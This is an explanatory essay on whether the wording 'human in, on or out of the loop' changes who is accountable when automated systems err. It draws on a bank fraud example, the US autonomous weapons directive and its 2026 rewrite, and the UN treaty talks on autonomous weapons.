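# Human in, on or out of the loop: whether the wording of oversight changes who is accountable

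## The loop terms and what it means to be accountable

"Human in the loop", "human on the loop" and "human out of the loop" describe the part a person plays while an automated system runs. The terms originated in control engineering, and people now apply them to weapons, aircraft, cars, credit decisions and software. They usually come with a promise of accountability. IBM told readers in 2024 that human-in-the-loop methods help ensure that a real person is accountable for what an AI system does. In *The End of the Loop*, the US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) cites that line as an example of the comfort the terms give, since it seems that someone will answer for the system if a human is involved anywhere.

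Armies, regulators and companies have changed these terms over the years or replaced them with others. It is hard to tell whether a change of wording changes who is accountable when something goes wrong, partly because the terms are imprecise and partly because "accountable" can mean several things.

### One payment, three arrangements

Suppose a bank runs software that looks for fraud, and the software picks out a tenant's rent payment as suspicious.

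If the bank keeps a human in the loop, the software can only propose a block, and an analyst has to approve it before it takes effect. If she is at lunch, the rent payment goes through.

If the human is on the loop, the software blocks the rent payment by itself. The analyst watches the blocks on a screen and can release any of them, but the payment stays blocked while she is away.

When the human is out of the loop (some writers say "off the loop"), the software blocks the payment without anyone approving or watching. The tenant may ring the bank the next day and reach a person, but that person had no part in the decision to block it.

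An attentive analyst gets the same results from the first two arrangements, which makes them hard to tell apart. But if she does nothing, the money goes through under one and is held back under the other.

### Where the words came from

A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with the setting and switches the heating on or off, which changes the next measurement. Engineers call this a closed loop because each action affects the next input. A human is in the loop when part of the circuit runs through a person, such as a pilot who reads an altimeter and moves the controls. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020) divides the study of these human-machine systems between 1940 and 1985 into three fifteen-year phases. Researchers first studied displays and controls, then modelled the whole closed loop with the operator inside it, and finally turned to computers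 that help the operator decide.

In a report to NASA, *A Review of the Field of Artificial Intelligence and Its Possible Applications*, Pedelty (1965) sorted control systems into closed loops without a human and systems "containing a human in the loop". Pedelty described the usual course of automation as three steps: get a system working with a human in the loop, find out what the human does to control it, and build machinery that does the same. If the copy is good enough, the designers can take the human out. Flying was partly automated in 1965, since an autopilot kept the aircraft steady but the pilot still had to watch for other aircraft, storms and obstructions.

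So the human in Pedelty's loop was a part that nobody had yet managed to replace. The review does not treat the person as a safeguard or as someone to hold accountable. The phrase took on those meanings later.

In ordinary English, a colleague who keeps you in the loop sends you news and expects nothing back. Research on automation uses the phrase in a similar way. Endsley and Kiris (1995) used the "out-of-the-loop" performance problem to describe operators who lose track of what an automated system is doing and then cope badly when it fails. In their experiment, an expert system took over a navigation task, and poorer awareness of the situation was associated with slower decisions after the system broke down. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) interpret this as a point about an information loop, which they distinguish from a control loop, where someone's decision changes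 what happens next.

A person can be "in the loop" in one sense but not the other. One analyst at the bank is notified of every block but has no power to release any. Another in the same office must approve hundreds of proposals a day but cannot see the customers' accounts. The bank could truthfully say that both are "in the loop", but neither is in a good position to answer for a bad block, because the first lacks control and the second lacks knowledge.

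The three-way distinction that lawyers still cite comes from the debate over weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, defined human-in-the-loop weapons as robots that select targets and deliver force only on a human command. Human-on-the-loop weapons select targets and deliver force under the oversight of an operator who can override them, and human-out-of-the-loop weapons do so with no human input. The US Air Force had already said in 2009 that people would increasingly be "on" the loop instead of "in" it.

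However, Human Rights Watch counts an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous, whatever its label, if its supervision is too limited. *Losing Humanity* quotes the military writer Peter Singer on C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. Singer says the operator has about half a second to overrule the machine, and few are willing to. The report connects this with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Human Rights Watch (2013) kept this qualification about limited supervision when it matched its classes to the different names that the US Department of Defense uses for the same weapons.

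### Gates and switches

Human Rights Watch thus mixed two tests, one about how the system works and one about whether the person can really do anything. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, separate them. They drop the picture of a person standing in or on something and define the terms by cause:

- A person is in the loop of a decision process if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution.
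- A person is on the loop if the process produces a decision whenever nobody outside it steps in, and the person is able to step in and prevent, change or override the result or the process.

An approver, in their image, is a gate. A monitor is a switch on a process that runs anyway.

On this test, an analyst who approves every proposal within a second, without reading it, is still a gate, because no block happens without her click. A monitor who watches closely and lets a block stand makes no causal difference to that block, though her watching still has value because she would have caught a bad one. When she intervenes, she becomes a necessary cause of that one outcome, as an approver would be.

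Baum and Laux also apply "on the loop" to people who are absent when the system acts, such as a manager who reads the logs every week and adjusts the settings, or one who fixes the limits in advance. By their own analysis, neither manager can change the particular decision the system is making. Most people would say both are out of the loop at that point, and that description is more useful for working out who could have saved the tenant's rent.

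The line between gate and switch runs through the middle of a much older scale. In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank, in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely controlled underwater vehicles and manipulators, and their report is the source of a ten-step ranking of how much a machine does for itself. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later put a plain-language version into its design standard, in the chapter *Automation* (2003). Applied to the bank, it looks like this:

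| Level | What the system does | The rent payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The analyst looks for fraud unaided |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | The software lists everything she could do |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It leaves her "block" or "ring the customer" |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It recommends a block |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | It blocks once she clicks |
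| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It blocks in ten minutes unless she objects |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | It blocks and sends her a notice |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | It blocks, and she can look it up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it judges this necessary | It blocks, and she may or may not hear |
| 10 | Acts without human intervention | It blocks, and she has no part in it |

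Between levels 5 and 6, the person's role changes in kind, from approving an action to being able to stop it. As Baum and Laux point out, the scale shows this step as just one more increment of machine authority. From level 7 upwards, the level alone doesn't determine whether the analyst is on the loop, because that depends on whether she learns of the block while she can still undo it. For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, the FAA's standard advises designers to go no higher than level 4, where the system suggests a preferred option.

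Even under the causal test, somebody has to decide what "the process" is. DiNapoli's example is adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. If the process is driving the car, including steering and deciding to turn the system on, the driver is in the loop. If the process is managing speed and distance, the same driver, doing the same things, is on the loop. Baum and Laux accept that their definitions work this way. In their example, one driver has several positions at once, because the car needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrules it, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could intervene.

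The bank has the same freedom to choose what counts as the process. If the process is blocking the payment, an analyst who can only release it afterwards is on the loop. If the process is the whole fraud case, and the bank cannot close the case without her signature, she is in the loop. Neither description is false. The bank could therefore reclassify its staff by redefining the process, without changing their work. It could also replace approval with a ten-minute window for a veto and keep the same job title. The wording is therefore weak evidence of whether the work has changed.

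### Four things that "responsible" can mean

Say that the rent payment was genuine. The block makes the tenant late, and the landlord charges a fee. Who is responsible?

One way to read the question is as being about who helped cause the outcome. If the block needed the analyst's approval, she contributed by giving it. An engineer also contributed by setting the threshold that made the payment look suspicious, as did a manager by deciding how many cases she would handle in an hour.

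Liability is a legal duty to pay for a harm or be punished for it. Here the bank might well be liable, as it employs all three people and holds the contract with the tenant.

Blame is other people's judgment that someone is at fault, whether or not a court would agree. The tenant may blame the analyst whose name is on the letter, or "the computer".

Accountability means having to explain a decision to someone who can judge the explanation and impose consequences. The head of the fraud department may have to do this before a regulator without having worked on the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that when something fails, people expect an account of what happened, and that complex systems make it harder to say who should give it.

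These four do not necessarily fall on the same person. Baum and Laux's gate and switch concern only the causal one, and they say their categories are descriptive, not prescriptive. An approver who clicks through proposals she has no time to read is a necessary cause of each one going ahead. Yet her oversight may be nominal, meaning that it exists in a job title or document but gives her no real chance to change the outcome. A monitor who has plenty of time but spends it on her phone causes nothing, in Baum and Laux's sense, when a bad block goes through, yet most people would judge her more harshly than the approver.

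Philosophers and social scientists have named two ways in which the match can fail. The first is the responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias started from the traditional rule that the maker or operator of a machine answers for what it does. He argued that if the machine learns, they can no longer predict its behaviour even in principle, so holding them responsible is unfair. Society must then either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or live with the gap. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. *Losing Humanity* likewise argues that holding the commander, programmer or manufacturer liable for a robot's unlawful attack would be difficult and arguably unfair, and that nobody can punish the robot.

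The argument depends heavily on prediction. A bank that cannot foresee which payments its software will block can still foresee that the software will block some wrongly, and can decide how many analysts to hire. Other kinds of responsibility may also remain when nobody deserves blame for a harm, such as a duty to explain it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) separate the gap in culpability, which Matthias had in mind, from gaps in moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility.

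The other failure is almost the reverse. Someone is held accountable, but it is the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this failure after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a human operator who takes the blame for a system they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology.

Elish's leading case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the relevant water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. Elish does not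 deny that the operators made the accident worse. But the early coverage included little about the managers, who had let a known filter problem continue and had told workers to test valves in a way that cut corners, or the designers, who had built a control room for an automated plant with limited human oversight.

The same accident can leave both a responsibility gap and a moral crumple zone. Even if no one can fairly be held accountable, there is still pressure to blame someone, and the operator is the person closest to the accident.

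### How a word could change who answers

Renaming an analyst does not change the software. It could still change who answers, and there are four ways in which that might happen.

How a system is described can affect which legal rules are applied to it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation attaches rights to decisions "based solely on automated processing", so those rights may not apply when a human is involved. Wilson and colleagues, who regard the loop terms as a way of making systems look safer than they are, also cite the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn. It excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to claim a human in the loop without giving details. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) sort other laws into those that require, encourage, discourage or prohibit a human in the loop. Such rules generally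 depend on what the human does, which a label cannot establish, but until someone checks, a customer or an official may have only the label to go on.

Wording can also assign a duty. If the bank's manual says that the analyst monitors all blocks, missing one is a failure to do her job, but it probably isn't if the manual says that she may review them. The phrase "human in the loop" can cover duties with different purposes. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that such a human might fill, with correcting errors and providing accountability under separate headings. A person needs time and information to catch mistakes, but only a name and a position to be answerable for them.

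A third possibility is that the wording changes how other people judge the human, without changing the law or anyone's duties. The University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'* describes "human in the loop" as an assurance that human judgment can always override automation. A juror or journalist who believes that assurance will look for the human's mistake. Experimenters can test this psychological claim by changing only the label.

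Finally, a word can change design and training, and through them the job itself. A company that decides its staff are monitors has a reason to give them what monitors need. The FAA standard lists many of these needs: failures that are impossible to miss, warnings early enough for the user to adjust, practice in taking over, and a clear indication of whether the user or the computer is to perform a task at a given moment. The same mechanism can also do harm. At Three Mile Island, the designers assumed that operators would have little to do, and so left them without the reading they needed. Support for monitors matters because monitoring is often the harder job. Baum and Laux, drawing on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation", note that a monitor has to stay vigilant without the engagement that comes from taking part. An employer who renames an approver a monitor, and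 changes nothing else except the default, has made her work harder while still holding her accountable for it.

These will sometimes be hard to tell apart from a fifth possibility, that the word changed nothing. New wording tends to arrive with new machinery, and a shift in who answers may be due to the machinery. Judging each of the following cases, from weapons policy to coding agents, therefore requires knowing what the wording was, what the person did, and who answered when something went wrong.

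## The US weapons directive: "human judgment" instead of "in the loop"

The US armed forces have used the loop terms in plans and speeches for years, but their binding policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and does not contain the phrase "in the loop".

The loop language came with an argument about speed. In 2009, an Air Force plan for unmanned aircraft forecast that people would move "on" to the loop and watch machines carry out certain decisions. General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who led the defence of North America against missiles and aircraft, urged a similar move at a Senate hearing in February 2020. He said the military had to get away from "human in the loop", or sometimes "the human is the loop". He wanted software that would respond to a threat at once, under human supervision but without waiting for approval. FedScoop's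 *AI needs humans ‘on the loop’ not ‘in the loop’* explains that hypersonic missiles were a particular concern because they can fly at 15 times the speed of sound and manoeuvre to avoid older detection systems.

That would have changed the default from waiting to acting, so the new preposition described a real change in the job. But FedScoop's account of the testimony includes nothing about who would be accountable if the software responded to a threat that wasn't there.

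### How the directive sorts weapons

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, whose office rewrote it, told reporters that the revision was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). The Arms Control Association also found that the main policy, on human judgment, had stayed the same.

In 2012, the directive defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, could select and engage targets without further intervention by "a human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists recorded at the time. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has only "an operator". The meaning is the same, because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

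The directive's classes depend mainly on who selects the target:

| Class | What the weapon does | Nearest loop term | Extra review by senior officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected | In the loop | No |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Selects and engages targets itself, but an operator can stop it before it does unacceptable damage | On the loop | Yes, unless it engages only equipment, in defence of bases, ships or vehicles |
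| Autonomous without such supervision | Selects and engages targets itself once someone has activated it | Out of the loop | Yes, unless it uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic means, such as jamming, against equipment |

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) matches the first two classes to the loop terms in the same way, but only roughly. The semi-autonomous class includes "fire and forget" missiles, some of which lock on to a target only after launch. The operator chooses the target, and military procedures make it likely that the missile will find only that target, but nobody has to be able to call it back. The operator is therefore in the loop when choosing the target but not during the missile's flight.

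A weapon's class also depends on how the military intends to use it. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop". Yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on whether to engage, which would put that person in the loop. Just Security points out that the drone could carry out the whole mission alone. Under the directive, a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes generally needs the senior review, but a weapon that the military intends to use only semi-autonomously does not, even if it could operate autonomously.

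So the label determines whether some of the Pentagon's most senior officials must approve the weapon. The directive also provides for officials to document why a weapon is exempt, and a later investigator could start from that record.

### What it requires, and of whom

Every weapon in these classes must pass realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. It must finish an engagement within the time and area the commander intends, and if it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. The controls must make clear which actions the operator performs, which the system performs, and how to switch functions on and off. Someone monitoring the weapon needs these features, but providing a switch does not by itself oblige anyone to monitor it.

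Senior officials review the weapon twice, before formal development and before it enters service. In the first review, two under secretaries, for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff have to approve the weapon. In the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The reviewers check, among other things, that the design allows appropriate human judgment, that it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

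The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment changes with the environment. A ship's crew facing a salvo of missiles has less time to think than a crew planning an attack for the next day. This flexibility leaves an investigator with no fixed standard for judging either crew.

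The directive's central provision on accountability requires people who authorize or direct the use of these weapons, or operate them, to act "with appropriate care" and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. The senior commanders of US forces in each region must also use a weapon in keeping with how it was tested and approved and how its operators were trained. A commander who sends a weapon approved for use against ships into a city has therefore broken a specific rule. If a commander uses the weapon as approved and it still hits a bus, the question is whether he or she took appropriate care.

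The provision does not divide fault among the three groups. Other people also have duties, because the directive incorporates the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, under which personnel remain responsible for developing and deploying AI as well as using it. An operator, a commander and an engineer could all have fallen short in the same incident.

### A requirement that officials keep citing

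Horowitz (2025) writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the words "human in the loop" are deliberately absent from the US directive, and that it prohibits no type of autonomous weapon. The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon supports him, since it describes a machine that selects and engages targets with no further human intervention.

Officials still describe the directive as requiring a human in the loop. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told reporters that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The official's statement is wrong if "the loop" means the decision to attack a particular target.

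Horowitz attributes the confusion to two different loops. The tactical loop concerns a particular shot, and the operational loop concerns the mission. There is always a human in the operational loop, because somebody approves the mission and sends forces into the field. The official was right in that wide sense, but even an unguided artillery shell has a human in the operational loop, so the phrase no longer distinguishes one weapon from another.

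Horowitz reports that many people inside the Pentagon believed autonomous weapons were prohibited, and he says such beliefs have held back their development. If so, the phrase "in the loop" has influenced what the military builds even though it was never in the policy. Horowitz wants the military to adopt these weapons faster and is defending his own office's work, so he is not neutral, but readers can check his claims about what the directive requires against its text.

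The one real commitment to keeping a human "in the loop" is in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of US nuclear policy, and covers all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. Outside nuclear policy, Horowitz would drop the loop terms and talk about human responsibility for the use of force. He also rejects "meaningful human control", a standard that campaigners want in a treaty, because it implies more supervision than many existing guided weapons receive.

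### The commander's decision

Horowitz argues that when no person approves the shot, the commander who authorized the use of force is responsible. He works through several weapons to show this.

The Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun that has defended US Navy ships since 1980. An operator normally controls it directly but can switch it to an automatic mode when there are too many incoming threats to track. Horowitz counts both the command decision to use the gun to protect the ship and the operator's decision to switch modes as human judgments.

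Horowitz then imagines a missile that searches for its own target in an area without communications. A commander authorizes the attack and an operator launches the missile, but nobody can overrule it afterwards. In another example, autonomous aircraft go out under mission orders to find enemy bombers and fire on them. No operator launches the individual missiles, and Horowitz names only the commander who authorized the mission as accountable. He expects an autonomous tank to need much more human oversight because it would meet such varied conditions on the ground.

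In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, the philosopher Wood (2026) argues that using "off-the-loop" weapons, which nobody can guide or override once deployed, can be permissible and leave clear lines of responsibility. He borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon will follow, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. Wood holds that the human has to be in the policy loop.

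He uses the example of his office thermostat, which he sets to 72°F and which then runs the heating without him. If a colleague with a medical condition visits and the room is too cold, he is at fault for not thinking of that, because he had control of the temperature and used it badly.

Wood describes how a deployer could restrict a weapon to reduce the ways an attack could go wrong. Some limits are physical, since a weapon with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. Others come from choosing the time and place. In his main example, an anti-tank weapon uses radar, sound and ground vibration to tell tanks from cars, but may mistake a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle for a tank. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farmland, or use it at night when farmers are unlikely to be out. The commander can also require several sensors to agree before the weapon fires,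 or load it with a list of markings it must not strike.

Wood calls a weapon limited in this way "will-extending" because it carries out what a person has decided. His conditions are that the people who deploy it understand it well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do, and that they are trying to obey the law. He also rules out weapons that keep learning in the field.

Wood is more worried about some systems that do keep a human in the loop. Decision-support software recommends targets for a person to approve. If that person just defers to the recommendations, Wood thinks the software has become "will-offloading", and the approver is "not meaningfully controlling anything". On this view, an approver can have less control than a commander who sends out a weapon that nobody can recall. Wood's argument does not settle whether real approvers defer like this. The directive may not address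 the problem, because it excludes systems that are not weapon systems, and the exclusion seems to cover separate software that only recommends targets.

### What the commander cannot foresee

A commander who releases a weapon to hunt for tanks does not know which objects it will fire on. Matthias's objection about unpredictable machines seems to apply here.

Wood replies that control over a weapon is different from control over every outcome. A soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which the enemy is firing does not know exactly where the fragments will go, or whether a civilian is inside. We still hold the soldier responsible for throwing it. Wood argues that if unpredictability cancelled control, a gust of wind that moved a bullet would cancel the shooter's control too. The commander who uses the anti-tank weapon knowing that it may confuse a bulldozer with a tank has accepted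 that risk.

If the weapon is so unpredictable that nobody can limit its effects, then on Wood's account the problem is probably that using it breaches the law of war, and the fault lies in the decision to deploy it. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians.

This reply works well for errors of a known kind. It is weaker when the situation changes after the commander approves the attack. In Just Security's example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the swarm may now search for them one by one. According to Just Security, it is also unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible if the swarm did so and violated the law of war.

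Under the directive, a general class of targets, such as one model of tank, does not count as a specific target group, so a swarm that may attack any tank it finds is an autonomous weapon. The directive does not settle whether the scattered tanks are still the formation that the operator selected. A commander can foresee that tanks under attack will disperse, and can order the drones to turn back if they do. Failing to give that order may well be careless. A commander who gave it is much less to blame if the drones misread the scene.

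Accountability is even harder to assign for failures that the tests missed. Wood's commander knows the weapon's weaknesses, but a real commander has to learn about them from engineers and testers. If nobody tested the weapon near bulldozers, the commander may have made a reasonable decision based on bad information. The testers and the officials who approved the weapon have their own duties, but the directive's duty of care in use covers only people who authorize or direct the weapon's use or operate it. Blaming the commander anyway would create a moral crumple zone, though the person blamed would be more senior than the operators Elish described.

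Being responsible is also different from being held to account. Horowitz describes the Phalanx as safe, and his other examples, like Wood's, are imagined. Neither describes a commander who had to explain an autonomous weapon's mistake and face consequences for it.

### The 2026 rewrite

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update to the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defense secretary) 90 days to issue it and required a review every year after that. According to Horowitz, the Pentagon previously had to review its directives only every ten years.

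The memorandum uses neither the loop terms nor "human judgment". It requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A person who corrects the software after a bad strike might satisfy that definition. Under the memorandum's "Accountability" section, commanders and heads of agencies remain "responsible and accountable", but the obligations in that section concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties, and it does not deal with a weapon that hits the wrong target.

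A week later Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, in a letter that a rushed update could weaken testing or limit the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). He feared strikes on American troops, allies or civilians, and suggested that an adversary might trigger such an incident to turn a host country against US bases. His six questions cover safeguards, briefings for allies and the staff available to respond to civilian harm, but not who would be accountable for a mistaken strike.

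The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed new wording in its draft of the annual defense bill. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the draft keeps "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that weapons must enable commanders and operators to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. The phrase is odd because people exercise judgment before a strike, whereas responsibility is largely something that others hold them to afterwards. It also covers commanders and operators together, so it does not settle which of them is accountable.

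The requirements attached to the phrase could matter more. Weapons would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an attack, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. On a strict reading, a missile that nobody can override after launch might not comply, although the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The records would help in a case like the scattered tanks, because an investigator could compare what the commander approved with what the drones did. The draft would also create a central database of failures and near misses.

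NOTUS reports that the draft does not specify what human judgment would involve. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. In the summer of 2026, Liang described the Senate provisions' path through Congress as uncertain.

The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. No replacement directive appears to have become public by early December, so the January 2023 version is the latest known wording, though the Pentagon may have revised the policy without publicity. Meanwhile, it has pushed ahead with a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring its scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. A memo of 30 November set a deadline of 7 January 2027 for sending Trump a nominee to lead the command, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

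### Contracts that depend on the policy

The directive's wording also matters to companies that sell AI to the Pentagon. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Liang describes the Pentagon's response as coercive and unprecedented.

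OpenAI's February agreement with the Department of War bars the use of the company's system to direct autonomous weapons independently "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" (*Our agreement with the Department of War*, 2026). How much this excludes depends on what the policy requires. Someone who believed the official quoted by NOTUS would expect the clause to exclude a great deal. If Horowitz is right that the directive requires human judgment but no human in the loop, the directive triggers the clause in very few cases.

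OpenAI's other safeguards include providing its models only through the cloud. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself. This safeguard may weaken if autonomy moves from single weapons to networks of weapons, as Just Security expects.

OpenAI also maintains that later policy changes cannot loosen the agreement, because the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was made. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) concludes from the published language and Supreme Court precedent that this appears to be wrong. The wording gives some grounds for doubt, since the contract cites the directive by its 2023 date in a sentence about testing, but the clause on human control refers only to "Department policy", without a date. If the paper is right, the Pentagon could change the effect of OpenAI's promise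 by rewriting its own directive.

The company adds that its cleared staff are "in the loop". It describes engineers who help the government and researchers who improve the systems over time, but does not claim that the model must wait for their approval. If the model can act without that approval, the staff are in the loop only in the sense of being kept informed or consulted, and would find it hard to answer for a particular strike.

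## The UN weapons talks: a treaty wording for human control

The US directive governs only US armed forces, but a treaty could hold many countries to the same standard. Diplomats in Geneva have argued over the wording of such a treaty for more than ten years.

The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Each of its five protocols covers one kind of weapon, such as blinding lasers. The convention has 128 member states, which decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol. In 2023 the member states asked a Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". The group had to draft the contents of an agreement without settling whether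 it would be binding.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft as of that December, covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon is still covered if a person set the target's parameters in advance.

### What each phrase would require

"Meaningful human control" started as a niche idea among campaigners. Many states and UN bodies then adopted it, while other states sharply disagreed (Kgomosotho, 2025, *New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles*). Its supporters include the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots. They want commanders to have enough understanding, time and power to direct an attack, and most want states to give up weapons that make this impossible.

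The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls for limits on targets as well as human control. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A tank remains a military object, but a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be back in civilian use by the time a weapon strikes it.

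The United States prefers its own directive's flexible standard of "appropriate" human judgment. Russia's position is similarly flexible. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Russian delegate called human control important for compliance with the law of war but wanted each state to decide what form it takes.

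The compromise was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". A group of states noted "growing convergence" on it in *CCW MSP 2025 WP.5* (2025), and by September 2026 more than 70 states supported the draft as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The phrase is as vague as its rivals, but the December draft attached a list of measures to it:

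- A human assesses the legal obligations, particularly the effects of letting the weapon identify, select and engage targets.
- The people responsible for using the weapon can anticipate and control its effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks.
- The weapon cannot significantly change the parameters of its mission without human intervention.
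- Someone can deactivate it in time, or it can destroy or disable itself.
- It stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

A commander could do all of this without approving any individual shot. The draft accepts self-destruction as an alternative to deactivation, so a missile that nobody can recall might still comply. The draft allows the human to be out of the loop between launch and impact, provided that people have set narrow limits beforehand.

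### What the drafts lost

The verbs around the phrase probably matter more than its adjectives. A November 2024 version prohibited the use of weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By December 2025 the text said only that such control was "needed" and that states "should" ensure it. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) asked for an explicit prohibition on systems that inherently lack it. A state that fields such a weapon would breach a binding prohibition before the weapon hurts anyone, but it may have done nothing unlawful if the text says only "should".

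The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, also moved the phrase from the part of the draft about existing law to the part about duties specific to these weapons, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* describes. That makes it harder to argue that the law already requires armies to keep this control.

The draft also lost a safeguard against nominal oversight. The July 2024 definition covered weapons that need "only nominal human input after activation". Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) welcomed this as a way to close loopholes. The December 2025 definition has no such wording, so a state could argue that its weapon falls outside the text because an operator clicks on each target, however little that operator knows.

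Human Rights Watch objected in January 2026 that the draft no longer required weapons to be predictable and reliable. The requirement was back by the July version, and the ICRC called it essential to making human control meaningful. According to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a Xinhua report relaying a *Washington Post* investigation, the United States and Russia then pushed to remove it on the last day of the talks. The two countries also had provisions removed that covered ethics and human review of targets before a strike. Each brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits.

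The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that the report still contained a requirement for control and human judgment, along with measures on accountability. Austria's delegate welcomed the common ground but complained that a few delegations had brought in fundamental changes at the last minute.

### An autonomous weapon hits a school

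International law already has rules on who answers for an unlawful attack, and they apply whichever phrase the diplomats choose.

Suppose an army is fighting near a town. A colonel approves a mission to destroy rocket launchers, and a captain sends an autonomous drone to search three square kilometres for an hour. A school in that area is having its drains replaced. The drone mistakes a stack of pipes in the yard for launch tubes, strikes, and kills twelve children.

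Under the law of state responsibility, what soldiers do in that capacity counts as the conduct of their state, even if they exceed their orders. This still applies when the drone is autonomous, because soldiers launched it. A claimant generally doesn't have to identify a guilty individual, but does have to show that the state broke an obligation, such as the duty to take feasible precautions to verify targets. If the army tested the drone well, studied the area and had no reason to expect the error, there may have been no breach, because the law of war allows for some honest and reasonable mistakes. The best evidence is in the army's test records and logs. Even a strong claim may never be heard, because the International Court of Justice can take a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and bereaved families cannot bring one there.

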